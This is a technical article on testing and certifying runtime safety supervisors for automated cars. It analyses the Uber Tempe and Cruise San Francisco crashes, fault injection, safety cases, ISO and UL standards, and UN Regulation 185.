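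The researchers then checked 50 new collisions. With an alarm threshold of 20%, the network detected 92% of them 0.4 to 0.8 seconds ahead, 72% at 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, 50% at 1.2 to 1.6 seconds and 38% at 1.6 to 2 seconds. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so the alarm must come at least 1 second before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At the 20% threshold, the alarm would come too late for such a stop in roughly a quarter to a half of the cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.6% raised the detection rate at 1.6 to 2 seconds to 98%. Steinecker and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, arguing that a low predicted probability isn't wrong just because no collision follows. That is true, but even if the estimates were exactly right, a supervisor that brakes at 0.6% would brake needlessly most of the time.

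The estimates also apply only to the policy that drove during training, in traffic where collisions were orders of magnitude more frequent than on real roads. The supervisor drives after a handover, so a budget would need a separate estimate for the supervisor's fallback. Engineers can check an estimate of 1% by collecting situations with that estimate and seeing whether about one in 100 ends in a crash. For an estimate of one in a million, they would need about 3 million such situations without a crash just to show that the true probability is no higher.

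## How supervisors fail and how to test for it

A crash rate shows how often a supervisor fails, but not why. To prevent a crash, the supervisor has to locate the other road user, calculate a large enough safety area, raise the alarm in time and have a manoeuvre that works without creating a new danger. Engineers can test each step with fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a signal or disabling a part and checking whether the car still avoids the crash.

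Tests should inject wrong information as well as component failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Both cars acted on wrong information, and no sensor or computer failure came to light in either, so a test that only breaks components would have missed the problem.

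The Uber and Cruise crashes are only analogous, because Uber's emergency logic and Cruise's crash response were parts of the driving systems rather than separate supervisors triggered by overlapping safety areas. They are still useful because each system failed at a step that a supervisor must also perform.

### A road user is missed or misplaced

To predict an overlap, a supervisor must detect the road user and get the direction of movement roughly right. The Tempe car detected the pedestrian early but got her direction wrong. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 20 m/s.

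| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
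| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it usually treated a walking person as stationary. When a classification as a vehicle or bicycle lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would follow its lane. The car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, and braking at 4 m/s² would have just stopped it in that distance.

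A supervisor working from the same list of objects would have made the same mistake. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the learned component and predicts how risky the component's output is. This monitor may recognise conditions in which the component often fails, but it can't detect a person who doesn't appear in the shared inputs.

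If the supervisor fails to detect a person, its log contains no record of them. Engineers need a second record to find these cases, such as sensor recordings that people label afterwards. An object that the supervisor has detected but misjudged is easier to find, because its classification changes repeatedly or its position jumps. These signs also appear on trips that end safely, so engineers don't have to wait for a crash.

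To test this step, engineers can delete an object from the supervisor's input, shift its position or change its classification. The fault has to last as long as a real one would. If a test hides a pedestrian in a random 20% of frames and the supervisor checks ten times a second, the chance that she stays hidden for a full second is about one in 10 million. But if the sensors can't distinguish a pedestrian from the background, she may stay hidden for several seconds.

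A test must also introduce the fault into every component it would affect in a real car. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a learned driving model a written description of the traffic in addition to its camera and lidar data. They added distance errors with a standard deviation of up to 5 m and speed errors of up to 30% to the description, and left out up to 20% of road users. The model drove no worse. But the camera and lidar data stayed intact, so the result doesn't show how the car would drive if its sensors missed a road user.

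Giving the supervisor its own sensors means more hardware to buy, calibrate and maintain. A cheaper remedy for the Tempe failure is to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, which Uber did after the crash. A supervisor can also ignore classifications and assume that anything near the road might move at walking speed. The pedestrian reached the car's path on foot, so a reachable set computed this way would have included the point of impact from the start. But the supervisor would also assume that every litter bin beside the road might move into the lane, so the car would brake for many objects that never move.

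### The area rests on wrong assumptions

The safety area is too small if the car brakes less well than the calculation assumes, even when every road user's position is correct. Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed the deceleration to grow by only 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 20 m/s, a car needs about 29 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, but about 42 m with this build-up. A designer who used only the 7 m/s² limit in the formula would make the area 13 m too short.

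Poor grip has a similar effect. If the supervisor is designed for braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s but the road permits only 5 m/s², the car is still travelling at 12 m/s where it should have stopped. Engineers can detect both errors by comparing the requested deceleration with what the car achieved, in every intervention and in ordinary hard braking. In a simulator, they can lower the friction without passing the change to the supervisor and find the value at which the car starts to crash. On a test track, a wet surface serves the same purpose. The remedy is to assume weaker braking or estimate the grip continuously, though the car then keeps a longer gap whenever the estimate is cautious.

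Assumptions about other people are harder to check. Uber's design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In San Francisco, the Cruise car was moving off from a traffic light when a pedestrian crossed in front of it against her signal. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that the car accelerated from about 2.5 to 6 m/s while she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. That prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't consider collisions between other road users.

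A supervisor can record every time a road user exceeds an assumed limit, for example by braking harder than expected, even if no overlap follows. This count measures how often a proof's assumptions fail in real traffic. In tests, scripted road users should break one assumption at a time by increasing amounts, until the supervisor can no longer prevent a crash. The scripts should include events that developers consider absurd. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track the pedestrian through such a collision, but Koopman points out that some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

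Widening the assumptions to cover every such case would bring traffic to a halt. A more practical remedy is to slow down when other road users nearby are on course to collide, even if their predicted paths stay out of the ego vehicle's lane. This adds some delay at busy crossings, but the supervisor doesn't have to predict where an injured person will land.

### The alarm comes late

Uber's software detected the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. It was designed to do this whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond its limits, so that it could check the hazard and look for another path while the human operator had time to take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had added the delay because it feared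 that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the pedestrian when the second began. Ignoring the time that brakes take to respond, the possible outcomes were roughly these:

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Building up gradually to Uber's limit | 15.5 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 8 m/s |
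| 9 m/s², which the car could achieve on that road | Stops just short of her |

Once the second had passed, even braking at 9 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 16 m/s. Real brakes take a moment to respond, so the vehicle probably could not have stopped in time, but it could have hit at a much lower speed.

The Cruise car also braked late. The pedestrian landed in its lane 6.6 m ahead when it was travelling at 8.2 m/s, and it sent a braking command about half a second later. It had slowed by only 0.2 m/s when it hit her. Koopman concludes that immediate braking would have avoided the impact. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, says the collision may have been unavoidable. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needed 4.2 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time only if its total delay was below 0.3 seconds. A computer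 can react that quickly, but it would have almost no time to confirm what the sensors had detected.

To find late alarms before they cause a crash, engineers should record when the object first appeared in the sensor data, when the supervisor raised the alarm, when the brakes responded, and the last moment the fallback could still have worked. An intervention with 0.1 seconds to spare deserves almost as much attention as a crash. Engineers can then add delays in steps of 0.1 seconds until the supervisor fails. At 20 m/s, each step adds 2 m of travel before the brakes respond, so the test also shows how much margin is left for a slower computer or worn brakes.

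A supervisor can partly avoid the trade-off by braking while it confirms the hazard and releasing the brakes if the alarm proves false. Passengers and following drivers then experience brief, needless braking more often. After the crash, Uber also changed its system to apply the maximum permitted braking even when that can only make a collision less severe.

### No manoeuvre is available

A timely alarm doesn't help if nothing can carry out the fallback. The Tempe car had brakes capable of 9 m/s², a factory-fitted Volvo system designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, and a human operator. Uber's software would not brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. The Volvo system, the closest thing to a separate supervisor, was off whenever the automated system was being tested. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before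 impact, looked up 1 second before, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB found that the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the phone. If a hazard arose at a random moment, there was about a one in three chance that she would be looking away. Video had captured her glances long before the crash, so regular checks could have revealed that the fallback was often unavailable. The system also gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. Its only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

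Engineers can test for this failure by removing a fallback at the moment the supervisor tries to use it. They can disable a brake circuit on a test track, put a car in the lane needed for an evasive manoeuvre, or have a remote operator not answer. The supervisor passes if it detects the problem and switches to a fallback that still works. It should also track which fallbacks are available before it needs them, and slow down or end the trip when the last reliable one is at risk.

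Duplicate brakes, computers and power supplies keep a fallback available after a single fault, but they add cost and parts that can fail. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues use dependability models to compare such designs for a motorway pilot that drives without human supervision, and note that earlier research had not sufficiently quantified the trade-offs. Redundancy would not have helped in Tempe, where the spare braking system worked but was switched off. Engineers therefore have to test the complete car as it will be configured on the road.

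### The manoeuvre creates a new hazard

The Cruise robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath it. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s before its final stop.

Exponent traced this to how the software located the impact. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software used an inaccurate track to classify the impact as a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't accept the position because of a map error. The car finally stopped because her body was obstructing a wheel, and the unusual wheel movement put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for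 up to 30 m.

Braking to a stop in lane would have been better here. Koopman criticises the term "minimal risk condition" because it requires only a stable stop, which need not be the least dangerous option. The car was stationary after the impact, then moved to reach a stop that its software rated more highly. Remote operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

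The harm may also be missing from the data. Cruise's car sent the remote operators a 14-second video of the collision that left out the dragging, and the company first classified the crash as minor. A recording of a supervisor's intervention should therefore continue until the car has stopped for good and someone has checked the surroundings. Engineers should also check whether the car was hit from behind, stopped for a long time in a live lane or made a second manoeuvre soon after the first.

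One suitable test is to place a dummy in a blind spot beside or under the car and send the software a false impact location or a faulty map. The car should stay where it is. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because they could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. Koopman recommends waiting for remote assistance after a collision and locating every vulnerable road user before moving.

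Waiting can also cause problems. In 2023, before the crash, Cruise robotaxis had blocked streets and hindered emergency services, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have encouraged designers to clear the lane quickly. Stopping in lane likewise protected the stranded cars but obstructed everyone else. A supervisor should stay put after an impact, but after an ordinary precautionary stop it can move aside once its sensors confirm a clear path.

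Needless braking can be a hazard too. In simulations, Li and colleagues added a monitor that triggered an emergency stop whenever the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds. The driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 32.49 to 22.02 out of 100. The car kept stopping for false alarms and restarting until it timed out, and its infraction score also worsened. This suggests that the monitor disrupted driving without making it safer.

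### A supervisor that never intervenes

Li and colleagues also tested a supervisor with the opposite problem. It was a Simplex design, in which a rule-based planner would take over from the learned driving model if the car violated one of two conditions:

- Before a junction where the route turns left or right, the model's planned path must point at least 20° in that direction.
- If the model applies more than a little throttle, the car must start moving within about 1.5 seconds.

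They logged 96 simulated runs, and neither condition was violated once. But the software around the supervisor also limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of the maximum at every step, whether or not a condition was violated. The scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Driving model | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.54 ± 3.00 | 34.10 ± 2.25 |
| Retrained on ranked driving examples | 32.49 ± 3.34 | 33.17 ± 1.42 |
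| Retrained, with a fuller description of the traffic | 40.45 ± 3.79 | 35.74 ± 1.37 |

The small gains in the first two rows could be due to chance. If they are real, they came from the limits on steering and throttle, since the supervisor never took over. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly credit the two safety conditions.

In the third row, the supervisor lowered the score by 4.71 points. The drop is unlikely to be chance, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Li and colleagues explain that the fuller description made the model steer sharply around hazards and that the steering limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but none of their ten configurations tests it by removing the limits. A cleaner test would run all four combinations of conditions on or off and limits on or off.

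The supervisor stayed silent even though the car drove unsafely. In the two supervised configurations that Li and colleagues logged, the car completed less than half of the route distance on average and committed many infractions. The supervisor did not check for the kinds of faults that occurred.

If a supervisor's log shows no alarms, the policy may be driving well, the alarm conditions may not match the real dangers, or a broken connection may be blocking the alarms. More uneventful driving won't reveal which explanation is right, so engineers have to create violations on purpose. To test the supervisor of Li and colleagues, they could feed it a straight path before a left turn, or hold the simulated car still while the model applies throttle. If it catches about 300 such violations without a miss, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of them.

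Those tests would confirm only that the conditions work as written. To find out whether they are the right conditions, engineers should look for a measurable sign that preceded each crash or infraction that occurred without an alarm. A car in service can also replay a recorded hazard to its supervisor at every start and check that the supervisor outputs a braking command. This takes little effort and detects a disconnected supervisor, but it doesn't test the sensors or the brakes.

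### When the policy changes

A supervisor that has passed all these tests may fail more often with the next version of the policy. The simulations by Terrosi and colleagues are a closer match here than the road crashes, because they involved a separate monitor. Between the second and fifth stages of training, the fall in coverage (the share of crashes the monitor prevented) outweighed the driver's improvement in all four kinds of traffic:

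| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The monitor still prevented more than half of the crashes in every case. Its separate lidar protected it from some shared sensor faults, but not from a change in the kind of danger it faced.

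Terrosi and colleagues replayed recorded trips and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, a method worth copying. If they had let it brake throughout, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising. Braking at 8 m/s² from the car's top speed of 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds, so the two-second window leaves little time for a slow response.

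The replay leaves out the harm done by false alarms. With the stage 5 driver in the heaviest traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of the safe time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 12 or 13 seconds if they are evenly spread. A real car that braked each time would be unusable, and other cars would run into it. A full test therefore needs a second set of runs in which the monitor can brake at any time.

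Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms in training would make its coverage fall further. This matters for any policy trained with a penalty for interventions, because the penalty trains the policy to avoid the dangers that the supervisor detects but not those it misses. The car may still become safer overall, but the supervisor's coverage can fall, and a test with the old policy won't show the drop.

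The proposed remedy is to test the policy and supervisor together after every change to the policy, which is much more work than approving the supervisor once. Engineers can reduce the work by automating the replays and keeping a library of injected faults, but the library must grow with each version. Replaying dangerous situations recorded with an old policy shows whether the supervisor still handles them, but engineers need new trips with the new policy to find out which dangerous situations it now gets into.

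## What a safety case can claim for a supervisor

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes a claim, for example that a car will crash less than once per million km on certain roads, and supports each step of the argument with evidence such as proofs, test results or crash rates. A reader may accept all the evidence and still reject the claim, because the argument also depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

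### How a supervisor lowers the standard for the policy

The argument for letting the supervisor carry most of the burden of proof goes back to Simplex and has five steps:

1. The policy may propose any action, even the worst one available.
2. The supervisor lets an action through only if the fallback manoeuvre would still work afterwards.
3. If the action fails that check, the supervisor carries out the fallback.
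4. The supervisor and the fallback are simple enough to verify.
5. The car is therefore safe whatever the policy does, so the policy can meet a lower standard.

The formula for residual risk, R = fq + u, shows how much lower. Solved for the overlap rate, it becomes

f = (R − u)/q

Suppose the claim is at most 1 crash per million km. Crashes without a registered overlap account for 0.2 of that, and one overlap in 500 ends in a crash. The policy may then cause up to 400 overlaps per million km, or one every 2,500 km. That is far easier than driving a million km between crashes unaided, but a policy that causes 800 overlaps per million km would still exceed the claimed crash rate, even if the supervisor performs as it did in testing. A new policy can also raise q, as Terrosi and colleagues showed, so the safety case must specify which version of the policy its figures apply to.

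The phrase "whatever the policy does" in step 5 holds only if q and u are zero. Only a proof can show that, and only under its assumptions. A developer who has test results but no proof can make a weaker claim that includes a limit on f.

Both versions hold only if the supervisor does not fail together with the policy, it covers every hazard, a working fallback always exists, and the car stays within stated operating conditions.

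### Testing the premises

Two systems with separate sensors are still not independent if they share a computer, a power supply, a map or a mistaken requirement. If the policy's software overloads a shared processor and delays the supervisor by 0.3 seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels another 6 m before it brakes. If one specification assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the teams that build the policy and the supervisor may both build that mistake into their systems. A test in which the two systems rarely fail together is good evidence of independence only for the causes of failure that occurred in the test.

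Coverage is harder to show. A supervisor that compares safety areas can prevent collisions with the road users it detects, but it won't intervene when the policy drives into floodwater or ignores a police officer's signal, because no areas overlap. For such hazards the policy must meet the full standard by itself, unless another part of the car deals with them. Zheng and colleagues found a similar divide in research on fallback planning. Methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar scenes, or scenes whose meaning the car must understand, currently rely on testing. Their review deals with "known unknowns", events whose form engineers know at design time but whose timing they can't predict, and no such guarantee covers a hazard that nobody thought of.

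The supervisor has to detect even a known hazard when it occurs. Zheng and colleagues give an illustrative rule that treats another car as committed to cutting in once the estimated probability exceeds 0.95. Up to one in 20 of those decisions will be wrong if the estimates are accurate, and more if they are overconfident.

Ice or a close cut-in can leave the car without a working fallback, so the safety case should state what the car does in that case. It should also cover the risk that another vehicle hits the car after it has stopped. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle regulations, a group of UN experts drafting guidance on automated driving has postponed the question of how to treat collisions that the chosen stopping place may have contributed to.

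An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers design it for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The supervisor's assumptions about grip and other drivers hold only inside that domain, but fog can form while the car is travelling at 30 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², the car then needs 7.5 seconds and about 113 m to stop, all of it outside the domain. A proof that covers the fallback only inside the domain does not cover this stop. The car also has to detect that conditions have changed, and if a neural network does this, that network needs as much scrutiny as the driving policy.

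### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. It grades safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest, and below A it requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Engineers may split one requirement between two components and lower the grades, which is called decomposition. A requirement at D can become two at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. The last option matches the supervisor argument most closely, with D for the supervisor and QM for the policy.

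This split requires the components to be sufficiently independent and each to be able to meet the original requirement by itself. A supervisor that relies on the policy to slow down first doesn't qualify. Developers must still design the policy to avoid the crash, although they can support the policy with less rigorous evidence. The split applies to one requirement at a time, so a supervisor that checks for too little braking does not justify a lower grade for the requirement not to brake hard on an empty motorway.

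A learned policy can also cause a crash without any malfunction, for example by hitting a wheelchair user because its training data included too few of them. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this kind of hazard, along with foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Decomposition under ISO 26262 alone therefore can't justify a lower standard for a learned policy, because many of the policy's errors aren't faults as ISO 26262 defines them.

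UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for road tests. It also calls for developers to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicles are in service. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds detail on AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, and ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, adds detail on the design and validation of a complete automated driving system. A supervisor can be part of the argument under any of these documents, but the developer still needs evidence about the policy for each hazard the supervisor doesn't cover.

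### Which collisions a system must prevent

No supervisor can prevent every collision, so a regulator has to decide which ones count as failures of the supervisor. In 2021 the UN approved a regulation for automated lane keeping, under which the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation bases "preventable" on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, but gives no figure for "reasonably foreseeable".

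One proposal for putting numbers to both terms comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. A situation is foreseeable if it occurs often enough. For each type of situation they look for a range of values, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, that satisfies

N(1 − P) = ε

Here N is how often that type of situation occurs per hour of driving, P is the probability that its values fall within the range, and ε is the rate of events that the developer may leave out. The recordings contain 1,300 cases of a car ahead slowing down in 63 hours, so N is 20.6 per hour. If ε is 0.1 per hour, the range has to include 99.5% of cases.

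They calculated the hardest foreseeable braking in two ways. One fits a smooth curve to all the cases, and the other fits a standard curve for extreme values to the hardest tenth. The limits are average decelerations over the whole braking manoeuvre:

| Harder braking left out | Curve fitted to all cases | Curve fitted to the hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
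| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

These differences matter because a supervisor's design relies on an assumption about how hard the car ahead may brake. From 20 m/s, a car stops in 85 m at 2.34 m/s² but in 37 m at 5.41 m/s². A supervisor designed for the lower rate would leave a gap 48 m too short if the car ahead braked at the higher rate.

Even at the stricter threshold, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would meet about 100 cases a day of braking beyond the limit, and similar allowances for cut-ins and other situations would add to that. The limit is an extrapolation, because 63 hours of driving should contain less than one event that happens once in 100 hours. All the recordings came from one car, with 20 experienced drivers on a single 50 km route. The method's main merit is that it makes the regulator's choice explicit, but the figures are too uncertain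 to copy into a supervisor.

To judge whether a collision was preventable, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulate a driver with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds who brakes at no more than 6 m/s². Reaction times vary, so they simulate each situation repeatedly. If the driver crashes in more than a set share of the runs, for example half, they class the collision as one that a human could not reasonably prevent.

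A supervisor may do better than this driver. At 20 m/s, a person with the average reaction time needs about 52 m to stop for an obstacle. A supervisor with a 0.5-second delay that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 m. If the obstacle appears 40 m ahead, a crash would be excusable under the human benchmark, even though a working supervisor should prevent it. The safety case should therefore set the supervisor's target by what its brakes and sensors can achieve, and treat the human benchmark as a minimum.

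A related dispute concerns which crashes manufacturers should report as failures. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would remove "collision" from the guidance's examples of failures to meet the UN requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and some can't be avoided. This is fair as a rule about blame, but engineers still need a record of every collision, because they can't measure a supervisor's failure rate from data that leaves out the cases judged unavoidable.

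### The UN regulation in December 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for complete automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft in December 2026. The depositary notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the binding version.

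A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to adopt into its own law. A country that decides not to adopt it must give written notice of the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027. If a person who is supposed to take over does not, the car must manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

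Both UN texts require a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they apply the human comparison without presuming that any one method is better, so much would depend on how critically the authority assesses the argument.

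Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British paper from September 2026. The guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, and proposals for a second round of amendments are due by January 2029. Britain has also raised the possibility of requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. These would test the call to a human operator, which is the weakest fallback in many designs.

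Japan has asked for a separate look at end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. It is concerned that investigators can't see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour reliably or find the root cause of an accident. A supervisor only partly eases this problem, because its log can show which check failed and when the supervisor braked, but not why the policy drove into the situation.

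The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's processes, including control of changes to a model, partly so that updates don't need a new approval. But for a car with a supervisor, those processes would have to include retesting the model and the supervisor together after each update.

In-service monitoring can also use events short of a crash. A European Commission paper tested two warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time-to-collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one normal drive at random, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Overlaps of safety areas also depend on distance, so they are a reasonable early indicator. They can't replace a count of crashes,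 because a measure that ranks about one pair in eight wrongly can miss a change in the kind of danger a car meets.

### Checkers in developers' own cars

Several developers describe a second system that checks or backs up the main one. The descriptions differ in what triggers the second system, and the trigger affects what a safety case can claim for that system.

In January 2026, NVIDIA presented a design that runs a learned end-to-end driving system alongside a conventional one. An evaluator lets the learned system drive when it is confident enough in the situation and otherwise relies on the conventional system. Such an evaluator may not react when the learned system is confident but wrong. The first car to use the design, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, launched with driver assistance that a person has to supervise.

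Mobileye describes a primary system, a fallback, and a guardian that checks the primary. If the guardian rejects the primary's output, the fallback takes over, so the car goes wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail. Suppose each part fails independently in one situation out of 1,000. Each of the three possible pairs then fails together in about one situation in a million, for a total of about three in a million. If a shared cause makes two parts fail in one situation out of 10,000, the total rises to at least 100 in a million. Mobileye uses separate camera and radar-lidar systems, which makes some shared causes less likely.

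Waymo's safety report describes independent collision avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system doesn't respond to an object, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. Zoox describes a collision avoidance system that runs alongside its main driving software. Both companies' designs are close to a supervisor whose fallback is braking.

These architecture descriptions show that developers take the idea seriously, but they don't include how many crashes the checker prevents, misses or causes. The stronger published evidence is about whole vehicles. Waymo has compared its cars' crashes over tens of millions of miles with those of human drivers, and de Gelder and Op den Camp cite a 2022 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared Waymo's system with a model of an attentive driver. Good results support a claim about the complete car, but they don't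 show that the checker contributed to them, since a very good primary system would produce the same results with a checker that never worked. To isolate the checker's effect, a developer would have to publish its interventions, the dangers it missed, and replays with it switched off.

### What a reviewer should request

A developer who wants a lower standard for the policy should be able to supply evidence for each premise. Some of the items below also appear in the UN discussions. Under a June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would document the limits of each simulator and describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and the diversity of its systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE has proposed that manufacturers analyse the root cause of each collision in testing and show, before approval, that they have dealt with any cause in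 the automated system.

| Premise | Evidence to request | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets its lower standard | The highest overlap rate that the claim allows, and the rate measured for the current policy | A policy that calls the supervisor too often |
| Independence | Every sensor, computer, power supply, map and requirement that the policy and supervisor share, with the effect of losing or corrupting it | One cause that defeats both |
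| Independence | The supervisor's failure rate in situations where this version of the policy failed | A joint failure rate obtained by multiplying separate test results |
| Coverage | A list of hazards that assigns each one to the supervisor, the policy or another part of the car | Hazards that everyone assumed someone else had covered |
| Coverage | Crashes and near misses without an alarm, found in recordings that people have labelled | Dangers missing from the supervisor's own log |
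| Coverage | The root cause of each collision in testing, and a test of the correction | A repair that suits one crash but leaves its cause in place |
| A fallback always exists | The states from which each fallback works, with the measured delay and braking | A trigger that comes too late |
| A fallback always exists | Tests that remove the fallback or the remote operator at the moment of need | A fallback that exists only on paper |
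| A fallback always exists | The car's behaviour after it stops, including any second manoeuvre | Harm caused by the stop or by moving off again |
| Stated operating conditions | Each assumed limit on grip, visibility and other drivers, and how often real traffic exceeds it | A proof whose assumptions often fail |
| Stated operating conditions | Tests in which conditions change while the car is at full speed | A fallback that works only inside the domain |
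| Stated operating conditions | The scope and limits of each simulator, and a comparison with road data | Simulated traffic that is easier than the real conditions |
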